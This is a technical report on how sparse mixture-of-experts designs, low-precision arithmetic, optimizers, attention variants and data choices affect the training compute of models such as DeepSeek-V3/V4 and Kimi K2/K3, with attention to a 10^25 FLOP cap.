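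Moonshot tested how much compute sparsity saves for *Kimi K2*. It kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active and varied the total number of routed experts. Moonshot measures sparsity as the ratio of total to active routed experts, which I will call the expert ratio; V3's is 32. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with an expert ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with a ratio of 48. A ratio of 16 required 1.39 times as much, and a ratio of 32 required 1.15 times as much.

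In Moonshot's small test runs for K2, doubling the ratio of total to active experts from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32, cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by 17 to 18% each time. At that rate, halving the compute takes more than ten times as many experts, and each doubling nearly doubles the parameters to store. A ratio of 64 did better still, but Moonshot chose 48 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. The test runs used around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP and K2 itself used thousands of times as much, so the percentages may not hold at full size.

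Moonshot's test included no dense model. In the closest comparison at full size, V3 reached the same loss as Llama 3.1 405B with about a ninth of the compute, but sparsity accounts for only part of that difference. At a much smaller scale, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, compared the dense Olmo 3 7B with their own sparse model, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. After post-training, the sparse model averaged 73.2 on their tests and the dense one 72.0. The sparse model needed 40% as much compute per token but had to store more than twice as many parameters. The two models also had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity either.

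In 2024, Ludziejewski and others found that sparse models beat dense ones at any compute budget when given smaller experts and better-chosen training lengths than in earlier work. As Abnar and colleagues recount, a 2022 study by Clark and others had found that the advantage of sparse models shrank as models grew. Ludziejewski and others attributed this partly to the 2022 study's design, which gave every model the same number of tokens and kept the experts at one size.

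### Many small experts or a few large ones

DeepSeek's design, DeepSeekMoE, splits the experts into smaller ones and adds a shared expert that processes every token. Splitting gives the router more combinations to choose from without increasing compute per token. A layer that uses two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs. If each expert is cut into four, the layer uses eight of 32, with the same total and active parameters, and the number of combinations rises to about 10.5 million. V3 uses eight of 256, which allows about 4×10^14 combinations. The shared expert can learn what is useful for all tokens, such as basic grammar, so the others don't each have to learn it.

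Finer splitting increases data traffic. A conventional layer sends every chosen expert a full copy of the token, so using twice as many experts doubles the traffic. *LatentMoE* (2026) describes a layer that first compresses the token to a shorter list of numbers, which the experts then process. If the list is half as long, each expert has half the parameters and receives half the data, so the layer can have twice as many experts and use twice as many for each token with about the same compute and traffic. Kimi K3 uses a version of this design and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts.

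DeepSeek, by contrast, made the experts larger in V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, they are 3,072 wide instead of 2,048, and each token uses six instead of eight, so the best expert size is evidently not settled.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Expert ratio | Total ÷ active parameters | FLOP for a dense model with the same total parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
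| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 18 | 6.0×10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 9.7×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 43 | 22 | 5.5×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 64 | 33 | 3.2×10^26 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 56 | 27 | tokens not disclosed |

The sparsity ratio, which is total parameters divided by active parameters, is a better guide to the saving per token than the expert ratio because it covers the whole model. It rose from 18 in V3 to 32 in K2 within seven months, then barely changed in V4-Pro and fell in K3. It lags behind the expert ratio partly because every token uses all the attention parameters and shared experts. Even if V3 used no routed experts, it would have more than 16 billion active parameters.

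Moonshot reduced this fixed part in K2 by halving the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens in attention. As a result, K2 has fewer active parameters than V3, although it uses the same number of experts per token and they are the same size. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2% but raised the compute for generating text with a 128,000-token context by 83%.

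### Keeping every expert in use

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on receives more training, so it improves and the router sends it still more. Experts that receive no tokens aren't trained. This is called routing collapse, and it leaves a large sparse model with the capacity of a small one, though it still takes up the memory of a large one. Even a mild imbalance slows training, because chips with lightly used experts have to wait for those with heavily used ones.

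The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that the training program adds to the prediction loss:

penalty = α × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i receives divided by its fair share, Pᵢ is its average share of the affinities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy layer, an even load makes every fᵢ equal to 1, and the penalty is α. If all the tokens and all the affinity go to A and D, those two have fᵢ = 2 and the penalty doubles to 2α. But the penalty also pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best, and a large α makes the model worse.

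In V3, DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert. The router adds the bias to the affinity when choosing experts but not when calculating their weights. After each training step, the bias of an overloaded expert falls by 0.001 and that of an underloaded one rises by 0.001. Suppose D stays overloaded and B stays underloaded in the toy layer for 55 steps. D's score for our token is then 0.731 − 0.055 = 0.676 and B's is 0.622 + 0.055 = 0.677, so the token goes to B instead. B's weight still comes from its original affinity of 0.622.

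DeepSeek compared the two methods on models with 229 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, each trained on 578 billion tokens. The model with biases had a loss of 0.652 bits per byte on the Pile, compared with 0.656 for the other model. It scored higher on a basic programming test (46.3% versus 40.2%) and on school mathematics problems (74.5% versus 70.7%), but lower on MMLU (67.2% versus 68.3%). Reducing the loss by the same amount through scaling would take roughly 13% more compute, according to the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues.

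A further experiment suggests that the biases help because they balance the load over a whole batch, whereas the older penalty balanced it within each sequence of text. On a model with a billion parameters, the loss was 2.258 with the sequence-level penalty and 2.253 with either the biases or a penalty applied to whole batches. Balancing over a batch apparently helps because a page of code can use mostly the experts that are good at code, as long as other pages in the batch use the rest. V3 retained a tiny sequence-level penalty, with α at 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence.

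At K3's level of sparsity, Moonshot no longer wanted to depend on a hand-picked step size. Its K3 announcement describes Quantile Balancing, which sets each expert's allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores. In the simplest form of this idea, an expert due 16 in every 896 tokens, or 1.8%, would take the 1.8% of tokens with the highest scores for it, with no gradual adjustment. Balancing can also cause problems after pretraining. Liu and colleagues froze the biases and switched off the penalty while tuning their model on human-style preferences, to keep the routing from drifting away from what the experts had learned.

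### Loss spikes in very sparse models

DeepSeek trained V3 without a single rollback, but V4's loss jumped suddenly during training. Rolling V4 back to an earlier state got training going again, but the jumps came back. DeepSeek found that they always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse.

Two changes helped. The first limits the values inside each expert to a range around zero, with 10 as the upper limit. The second, Anticipatory Routing, picks a token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, while the current copy does the rest of the calculation. This breaks the loop in which a bad update changes the routing, which then leads to a worse update. Anticipatory Routing slows training by about 20% while it is running, so DeepSeek's software switches it on only after a jump and switches it off later. DeepSeek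 admits it doesn't fully understand why either change works.

K3 had a related problem because compressing the token and expanding it again adds matrix multiplications to each expert's path. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, nearly four matrix multiplications in a row made the values grow out of control at K3's size. To limit this growth, Moonshot rescaled the values before the expansion step and designed a new activation function, the non-linear step inside an expert.

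There is little evidence that sparsity caused these problems. K2 has an expert ratio of 48 and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without one jump in its loss, although it needed a separate fix for exploding values in attention. V4 also differed from V3 in its attention, its optimizer and the connections between its layers, and DeepSeek has not published a test that separates the effects of these changes from those of sparsity.

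### Memory, traffic and serving

Sparsity saves arithmetic but not memory, because any token may be sent to any expert, so all the experts must stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Holding it requires five of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes, or at least ten such chips, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more. Training takes far more memory, since it also stores intermediate results and the optimizer's records for each parameter.

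The experts of one layer don't fit on one chip during training either. DeepSeek spread each V3 layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. The chips must send each token to its experts and return the results, which for V3 means up to 8 experts × 58 layers × 7,168 numbers ≈ 3.3 million numbers per token in each direction on the forward pass alone. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and overlapped most of the communication with the arithmetic.

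FLOP counts don't include memory or communication, and Abnar and colleagues left both out of their analysis. The sparsity that gives the lowest loss per FLOP can therefore be too high for the cluster training the model, as the title of *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* suggests.

Sparse models also need many users to run efficiently. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether the expert has one token to process or hundreds, so processing is most efficient when many tokens share each read. An expert in V3 receives on average one in 32 of the tokens being processed. To give every expert 256 tokens, the upper end of DeepSeek's usual range when serving V3, the system must process 8,192 tokens at once. With V4-Pro's ratio of 64, it would need 16,384. A large company can fill such batches, unlike someone running a downloaded copy for a few people.

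### Recall and reasoning

If total parameters store knowledge and active parameters do the processing, sparse models should be better at recalling facts than at reasoning. Abnar and colleagues found some support for this when they compared models with the same pretraining loss but different levels of sparsity. Sparsity made no difference on tests of world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, where the model has to work out the answer from a passage. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Jelassi and others in which adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning levelled off below that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

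The results of full-size models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek tested three of its models before post-training, with these scores in per cent:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters (billions) | 671 / 37 | 284 / 13 | 1,600 / 49 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
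| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval (basic programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |

V4-Pro answers nearly twice as many factual questions correctly as V4-Flash, but their scores are much closer on the other tests. This contrast may arise partly because BBH scores are already high and leave little room for improvement. V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters, so its total size may not fully explain its lead on facts. V3.2 answers fewer factual questions correctly than V4-Flash despite having more than twice as many parameters, so the training data and methods must also matter a great deal. In mathematics and programming, V3.2 scores higher than the newer V4-Flash on MATH and BigCodeBench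 but lower on MGSM and HumanEval, so its larger number of active parameters gives it no consistent lead.

The evidence from reading comprehension is mixed. V3 scored lower than the dense Llama 3.1 405B on school reading tests, which fits the pattern, but it scored 3 points higher on DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage. V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, beat the dense Qwen2.5-72B on the same school tests with only 21 billion active parameters. If sparsity harms reading at this scale, other differences between the models can easily hide the effect.

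Longer reasoning can compensate for a small number of active parameters, because each extra token a model writes before answering adds another round of processing. In the experiments by Abnar and colleagues, sparse models gained more from working step by step than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Longer reasoning doesn't close V4-Flash's gap in knowledge, however, because it can't supply facts the model never stored.

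## Telling savings in FLOP from savings in time and money

Sparsity reduces the number of operations needed to train a good model. Much of the other engineering behind DeepSeek-V3 and its successors makes each operation faster or cheaper but doesn't reduce the FLOP count. The distinction matters because a cap at 10^25 FLOP limits the number of operations, not what they cost. A third kind of technique helps mostly after training, when people use the model.

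| What the technique saves | Techniques | Effect on training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time and money per operation | 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, overlapping communication with computation (DualPipe, MoonEP), higher utilization | none |
| Operations needed to reach a given capability | multi-token prediction, the Muon optimizer, changed residual connections | fewer for the same capability |
| Memory and computation when the finished model runs | latent attention, compressed sparse attention, linear attention | small when training texts are short, large when they are long |

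### 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are less precise. The format DeepSeek chose for V3 has only eight steps between 1 and 2, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%. The largest number it can hold is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Training produces numbers well outside this range, so the software multiplies them by a scaling factor before converting them and reverses the scaling afterwards.

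The usual practice is to multiply a whole matrix by one factor, chosen so that its largest entry becomes 448. A single outlier can then make the other entries inaccurate. If the largest entry is 20,000, the factor is 0.0224, and an entry of 0.04 becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek instead gave each small block of numbers its own factor. In a block whose largest entry is 2, the factor is 224, so 0.04 becomes 8.96, rounds to 9, and converts back to 0.0402. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a block was either 128 numbers from one token's list or a 128-by-128 square of the model's parameters.

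A second problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. V3's software therefore moved the running total into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits: the vocabulary table, the output layer, the routers, attention, and the normalization steps that keep values in a steady range. The master copy of the parameters stayed in 32 bits.

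Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek's engineers knew of no large open model that had used it before V3. In DeepSeek's trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training, which DeepSeek considers within the random variation between runs. At worst, 8-bit arithmetic slightly raises the FLOP needed for a given quality, since offsetting a 0.25% higher loss would take about 5% more compute by the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues.

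The speed-up is also less than double in practice, because only the large matrix multiplications run in 8 bits. If these take 80% of the time in a 16-bit run, halving that time makes the whole run 1.67 times as fast.

Using 4-bit numbers has so far saved mainly memory. DeepSeek stores the routed experts of V4 in 4 bits, after preparing them for this in post-training, and Moonshot also stores the experts of Kimi K3 in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

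### Keeping the chips busy

DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips, each of which passes its results to the next. At the start of a batch, the last group is idle until the first portion of text has passed through the other fifteen. DeepSeek gives formulas for this idle time, which can be compared across schedules by assuming that the forward pass for one portion takes one unit of time and the backward pass takes two, half of it spent on the layer's own parameters. Under a common older schedule, each group is idle for 45 units per batch. Under DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, which feeds text in from both ends of the chain, each group is idle for 14. Another published schedule had already achieved 15, so the improvement in idle time alone was small.

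DualPipe's larger benefit is that it overlaps calculation with the traffic to and from the experts, which would otherwise take up about half of the chips' time. It pairs the forward pass of one portion with the backward pass of another, so that one can calculate while the other is sending tokens. This requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters, and 20 of each chip's 132 processors are set aside to handle traffic.

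Uneven routing also wastes time. If one chip receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, a chip with an average load is idle for a third of the step. *MoonEP*, the communication library that Moonshot released with Kimi K3, removes the imbalance by temporarily copying overloaded experts onto chips with spare capacity, so every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens.

The time saved can be large. *Mixture of Kittens*, from the company behind the programming tool Cursor, describes software that overlaps communication with computation. With it, the company's production training processed 1.41 times as many tokens per second. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026) describes a layer design that needs less communication. With that design, a model with 4 billion parameters trained in 34 hours instead of 55 and reached similar quality.

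Recomputation saves memory but adds operations, which the EU's rules don't count. K3's training software determines for each intermediate result whether to keep it, move it to slower memory, compress it to 8 bits or recompute it, as 华尔街见闻 describes.

### Predicting two tokens at once

V3 learned to predict both the next token and the one after it. In the text "the cat sat on the mat", the main model at "sat" predicts "on". An extra module then combines the main model's internal representation at "sat" with the actual next token, "on", and predicts the second "the". Training adds the module's loss to the main loss with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

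DeepSeek suggests this might help because the model gets more feedback from the same text and may learn to prepare for tokens further ahead. The finished model can run without the module, though the module can speed up text generation by drafting tokens for the main model to check.

Based on V3's published dimensions, the multi-token prediction module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token on top of the main model's 37 billion, which adds 1.4×10^23 FLOP over all of pretraining. Kaplan's law implies that using this extra 4% of compute for more ordinary training would have lowered the loss by only 0.2%, so multi-token prediction needs only a small benefit to be worthwhile. DeepSeek reports that the method improved overall benchmark performance, and kept it unchanged in V4.

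### The Muon optimizer

The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets each parameter's step size separately, based on that parameter's recent history. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. A proposed change to a matrix usually has a few strong directions, which reflect patterns common in the text, and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong, so that the model also learns quickly from rare patterns.

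It does this by repeated matrix multiplication. Each round changes the strength s of every direction to

3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, a direction that started with a strength of 0.9 has a strength of 0.68, and one that started at 0.1 has a strength of 0.71. The extra arithmetic is minor because it happens only once per batch. For one of V4-Pro's expert matrices at the largest batch size, five rounds would add less than 1% to the FLOP spent on training that matrix.

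Advocates of the Muon optimizer have claimed large savings in compute. *Muon* (2025) found that it needed only 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach any given loss, and that the advantage grew slightly with model size. At equal compute, Muon's final loss was 2 to 4% lower. Under Kaplan's law, AdamW would need 1.5 to 2.3 times the compute to match that, so the two results are consistent. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon gave a better trade-off between compute and training time than AdamW. Moonshot had earlier used Muon to train Moonlight, a sparse model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonlight had 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

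These results don't establish that Muon halves the compute needed for a model like V4-Pro. Most of the direct comparisons used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller, and the outcome depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each optimizer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned both and found that Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that changing only the schedule for shrinking the step size raised the loss of a small model trained with Muon from 3.296 to 3.334. That 0.038 increase is larger than Muon's smallest advantage over AdamW, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for part of a reported gain.

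Muon also has side effects. Training with Muon caused the attention instability that Moonshot had to fix in K2, as *Kimi K2* explains. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) examined the biases that developers use to spread tokens evenly among experts. In some layers of K2, K3 and GLM-5, all trained with Muon, the biases kept most tokens away from the expert with the highest score. This almost never happened in V3, which DeepSeek trained with AdamW. But it also almost never happened in V4-Pro, which was trained with Muon, so the optimizer can't be the whole explanation.

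V3 reached the frontier without Muon, so a low-compute model can get there without it. But if Muon does halve the compute needed at full size, adopting it would help a developer under a compute cap as much as doubling the cap.

### Changed connections between layers

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a single list of numbers that runs through the whole network, called the residual stream. Hyper-connections widen this stream into several parallel ones. If X stands for the set of streams and F for the layer, each layer computes

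new X = B X + C F(A X)

A combines the streams into one input of normal width, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. The layer needs no more computation than before, so the extra arithmetic is small.

When DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. The effects of the mixing steps multiply, so if each step enlarged the signal by 10%, the signal would grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers. In V4, DeepSeek therefore required B to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. For example, if two streams hold 3 and 1, a B that keeps 80% of each stream and exchanges 20% gives 2.6 and 1.4. The total is still 4, and further mixing steps can't increase it. The software enforces the rule by rescaling the columns and rows of B in turn, 20 times.

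DeepSeek introduced these connections to make the model more capable, but V4's scores can't show how much they contributed, because so much else changed at the same time. Kimi K3 uses a different scheme, in which a layer learns how much to draw on each earlier block of layers instead of receiving their sum.

### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain

In the K3 announcement, Moonshot reports that the model's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2. Moonshot fitted a scaling curve to each design and compared them at the same loss on text held out from training. As codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K2's design needs 2.5 times as much training compute as K3's to reach that loss. This is a saving in FLOP, and if it holds at full size, Moonshot could now match K2's loss with about 1.2×10^24 FLOP instead of 3.0×10^24.

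The comparison held only the loss fixed. The architecture, the training data and the training recipe all changed, and Moonshot retuned the batch size, the size of the optimizer's steps, the number of tokens per parameter and the shape of the model for K3, according to Neurohive. Retuning is fair, since settings that suit one design can handicap another, but it means nobody can credit the gain to any single change. Greater sparsity probably explains little of the gain, because raising the expert ratio from K2's 48 to K3's 56 would save about 5% at the rate Moonshot measured for K2. The Muon optimizer explains none of it, because K2 used Muon too.

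The measure also covers only how well a model predicts text, and two models that predict text equally well may differ in programming ability. If the held-out text resembles K3's training data more than K2's, part of the gain comes from that closer match. The size of the gain is not unusual, however, since K3 came out a year after K2 and Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of about threefold.

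Some accounts confuse this gain with savings in time. The trade magazine Open Source For You, for example, describes MoonEP, a communication library, as a key component in achieving the 2.5-fold improvement. Such a library can make a very sparse model practical to train, but it doesn't change how much the model learns from each operation. Any time MoonEP saved would be in addition to the 2.5-fold gain.

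### Attention that is cheaper to run

When a model writes text, it stores data about every earlier token for attention to use. For each token, an ordinary design stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every attention head in every layer. V3 has 128 heads and lists of 128 numbers, so this design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer, from which each head reconstructs its own keys and values, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. At 2 bytes per number, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes instead of about 510.

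This saving matters when people use the model. During pretraining the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so it doesn't need to keep such a record from one step to the next. Latent attention also makes the attention matrices smaller, but how much compute this saves depends on which design V3 is compared with. If V3 had kept its 128 heads and used ordinary attention, it would have had about 54 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and pretraining would have taken 46% more FLOP. V3 saved just 3% compared with a more conventional design, which would have had only 56 heads because their combined width usually equals that of the model.

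V4 goes further by shortening the record itself. Some of its layers merge the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one, then select the most relevant merged entries for each new token. Others merge many more tokens at a time but use every merged entry. DeepSeek calculates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token that V3.2 needs, and a tenth of the memory for the record. The 27% can't be applied to a compute cap because DeepSeek counts in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which adjusts for the precision of each operation, whereas the EU counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

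In most of Kimi K3's layers, Moonshot replaced the growing record with a fixed 128-by-128 table of numbers per head. For each new token, the layer scales the table's values down slightly, removes what was stored under a similar key, and adds a new entry. This takes the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the tenth. But a table of fixed size can't reproduce everything that was written to it, so 24 of the 93 layers still use latent attention over the whole text.

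These designs start to save training FLOP when the training texts are long. V3 trained almost entirely on texts of about 4,000 tokens, where attention takes little compute, followed by two short phases at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Those two phases covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training tokens. They took 119,000 chip hours, about five times as many per token as the rest of pretraining, so more efficient attention could have saved at most 4% of V3's chip hours.

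K3's pretraining used texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and up to a million in a final stage. By Kaplan's formula for attention, full attention in all 93 layers would have added about 70% to K3's compute per token at 64,000 tokens. K3 uses it in only 24 layers, which adds under 20%. Reinforcement learning on long tasks benefits in the same way, so these savings will matter more under a cap as post-training grows.

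### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0×10^24 FLOP. It rents 2,048 H800s at $2 an hour each and reaches 35% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would at best double its speed. The table compares finishing the same run sooner this way with two other choices: using the extra speed to train on twice as much text, and staying with 16-bit arithmetic but adopting a method that reaches the same quality with half the tokens.

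| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, twice the text | 16-bit, better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 60 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Chip hours | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 7.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Cost | $14.4 million | $7.2 million | $14.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Days | 147 | 73 | 147 | 73 |
| Training FLOP | 9.0×10^24 | 9.0×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 | 4.5×10^24 |

The switch to 8-bit arithmetic halves the cost and the time but leaves the model just as close to 10^25 FLOP. The better method has the same cost and duration as the 8-bit run but uses half the FLOP. An outsider who knew only the cost and dates of the two runs could not tell them apart without also knowing the number of tokens or the speed of the chips.

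Cheaper operations also make it easier to exceed 10^25 FLOP. In this example, $10 million buys 6.2×10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit speed and 1.25×10^25 at the 8-bit speed. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 is therefore not in itself evidence that the model was under 10^25 FLOP.

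## Choosing how much data to use and which data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between active parameters and tokens. Most developers of low-compute models now train a small model on a lot of text. The choice of text also matters. In one set of small experiments, six years of improvements in data saved about three times as much compute as six years of improvements in model design.

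### More parameters or more text

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. For dense models, the answer was about 20 tokens per parameter, as *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built with it. Under the rule, 10^25 FLOP would pay for a dense model with 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Here are that model and three smaller ones with the same training compute:

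| Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | FLOP to generate 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 billion (Chinchilla rule) | 5.8 trillion | 20 | 5.8×10^25 |
| 100 billion | 16.7 trillion | 167 | 2.0×10^25 |
| 50 billion | 33.3 trillion | 667 | 1.0×10^25 |
| 20 billion | 83.3 trillion | 4,167 | 4.0×10^24 |

Developers depart from the Chinchilla rule mainly because it accounts only for the compute used in training. A popular model may generate so much text that running it takes more compute than training it did, and reinforcement learning also involves generating a lot of text. A smaller model needs less compute for both. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters, puts the near-optimal range for training alone at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but Microsoft uses 500 to 1,000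 for its main runs to get a compact model that takes less compute to run. Training MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.55 trillion tokens took 7.0×10^24 FLOP, and Microsoft considers the model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Other developers have also increased the number of training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 per active parameter, V4-Pro on 670 and V4-Flash on about 2,500.

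Training a smaller model for long enough to match a larger one takes more training compute. The scaling law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* gives a rough estimate of how much more. Suppose each model has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, and experts a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network. To match the model with 100 billion active parameters, the one with 50 billion would need 49 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, or 47% more compute. The one with 20 billion would need about five times as much compute. These figures are a long extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the law had 2.7 billion active parameters.

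Alibaba's dense models allow a full-scale comparison between a larger model and a smaller one trained on more data. Qwen3-32B has less than half the parameters of Qwen2.5-72B but trained on twice as many tokens (36 trillion, up from 18 trillion), using about 11% less compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two performed about equally well before post-training. Qwen3-32B scored higher on MMLU-Pro (65.5% to 58.1%) and on programming, but lower on MMLU (83.6% to 86.1%). Better data probably helped to offset the smaller size.

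For mixture-of-experts models, researchers disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Greater sparsity favours fewer active parameters and more tokens. But the scaling law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP, puts the optimum near 25 tokens per active parameter, far below Microsoft's range. The best ratio also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* found that memorization improved with more parameters, while reasoning performance peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter. V3 and V4-Pro are close to that, at 22 and 21. V4-Flash has 113, yet DeepSeek reports that it reasons about as well as V4-Pro when it can think for longer.

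### Filtering and deduplication

Raw web pages contain menus, spam and machine-generated filler. Developers remove the worst with simple rules, then often use a small trained model, called a classifier, to score what is left. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026) trained identical models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on web pages that a classifier rated highly educational averaged 11.8 on 12 benchmarks, while the model trained on the lowest-rated pages averaged 8.8. A model trained on DCLM, a web collection filtered differently, averaged 13.8, so the choice of filter matters a good deal.

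Quality classifiers may be better at finding bad text than at ranking good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) damaged good text to varying degrees and found that models learned more from the less damaged versions. Text sorted by a quality classifier did not show the same pattern.

Microsoft AI deduplicates its data by removing exact copies, near copies and pages built from a common template. It also thins out documents by different people that have nearly the same content, such as thousands of solutions to one programming exercise.

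Duplicates can do more harm in large runs than small tests suggest, so a developer who picks data using small models can choose the wrong mix for a large one. Microsoft AI trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens each, which took 2.8×10^24 FLOP per model, nearly as much as V3. One model's data mix contained more science and the other's contained more code. In small trials, the science-heavy mix had been better at predicting scientific text. In the large runs it led at first, but the code-heavy mix overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the code-heavy mix.

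### Mathematics, code and scanned documents

Microsoft's final mix for the main 30-trillion-token phase contains surprisingly little ordinary web text:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 54.6% | 2.2 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.4% | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 3.1% | 1.7 |
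| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 14.9% | 0.6 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Microsoft arrived at these shares partly by training several thousand small models on different mixes. It scored each by its loss on private test material, with programming counting for half the total. More mathematics, science pages and PDFs lowered the loss on graduate-level physics, but more code did not. The mix therefore reflects what Microsoft wanted the model to be good at.

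PDFs are valuable because many textbooks and scientific papers exist in no other form. For Qwen3, Alibaba extracted text from PDFs with a model that can read images, then used Qwen2.5 to clean it up. This produced trillions of additional tokens. Alibaba also used other Qwen models to generate trillions more in the form of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Both sources helped Alibaba double its training data between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

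DeepSeek also more than doubled its data between V3 and V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages, added text in more languages, and favoured scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek has not published tests showing how much each change helped.

### Rewriting scarce text

When good text runs short, a developer can train on it several times, but the model learns less from each additional pass and becomes more likely to memorize the wording. Alternatively, the developer can use a language model to rewrite each passage in new styles while keeping the facts, so that the model in training sees each fact in several forms.

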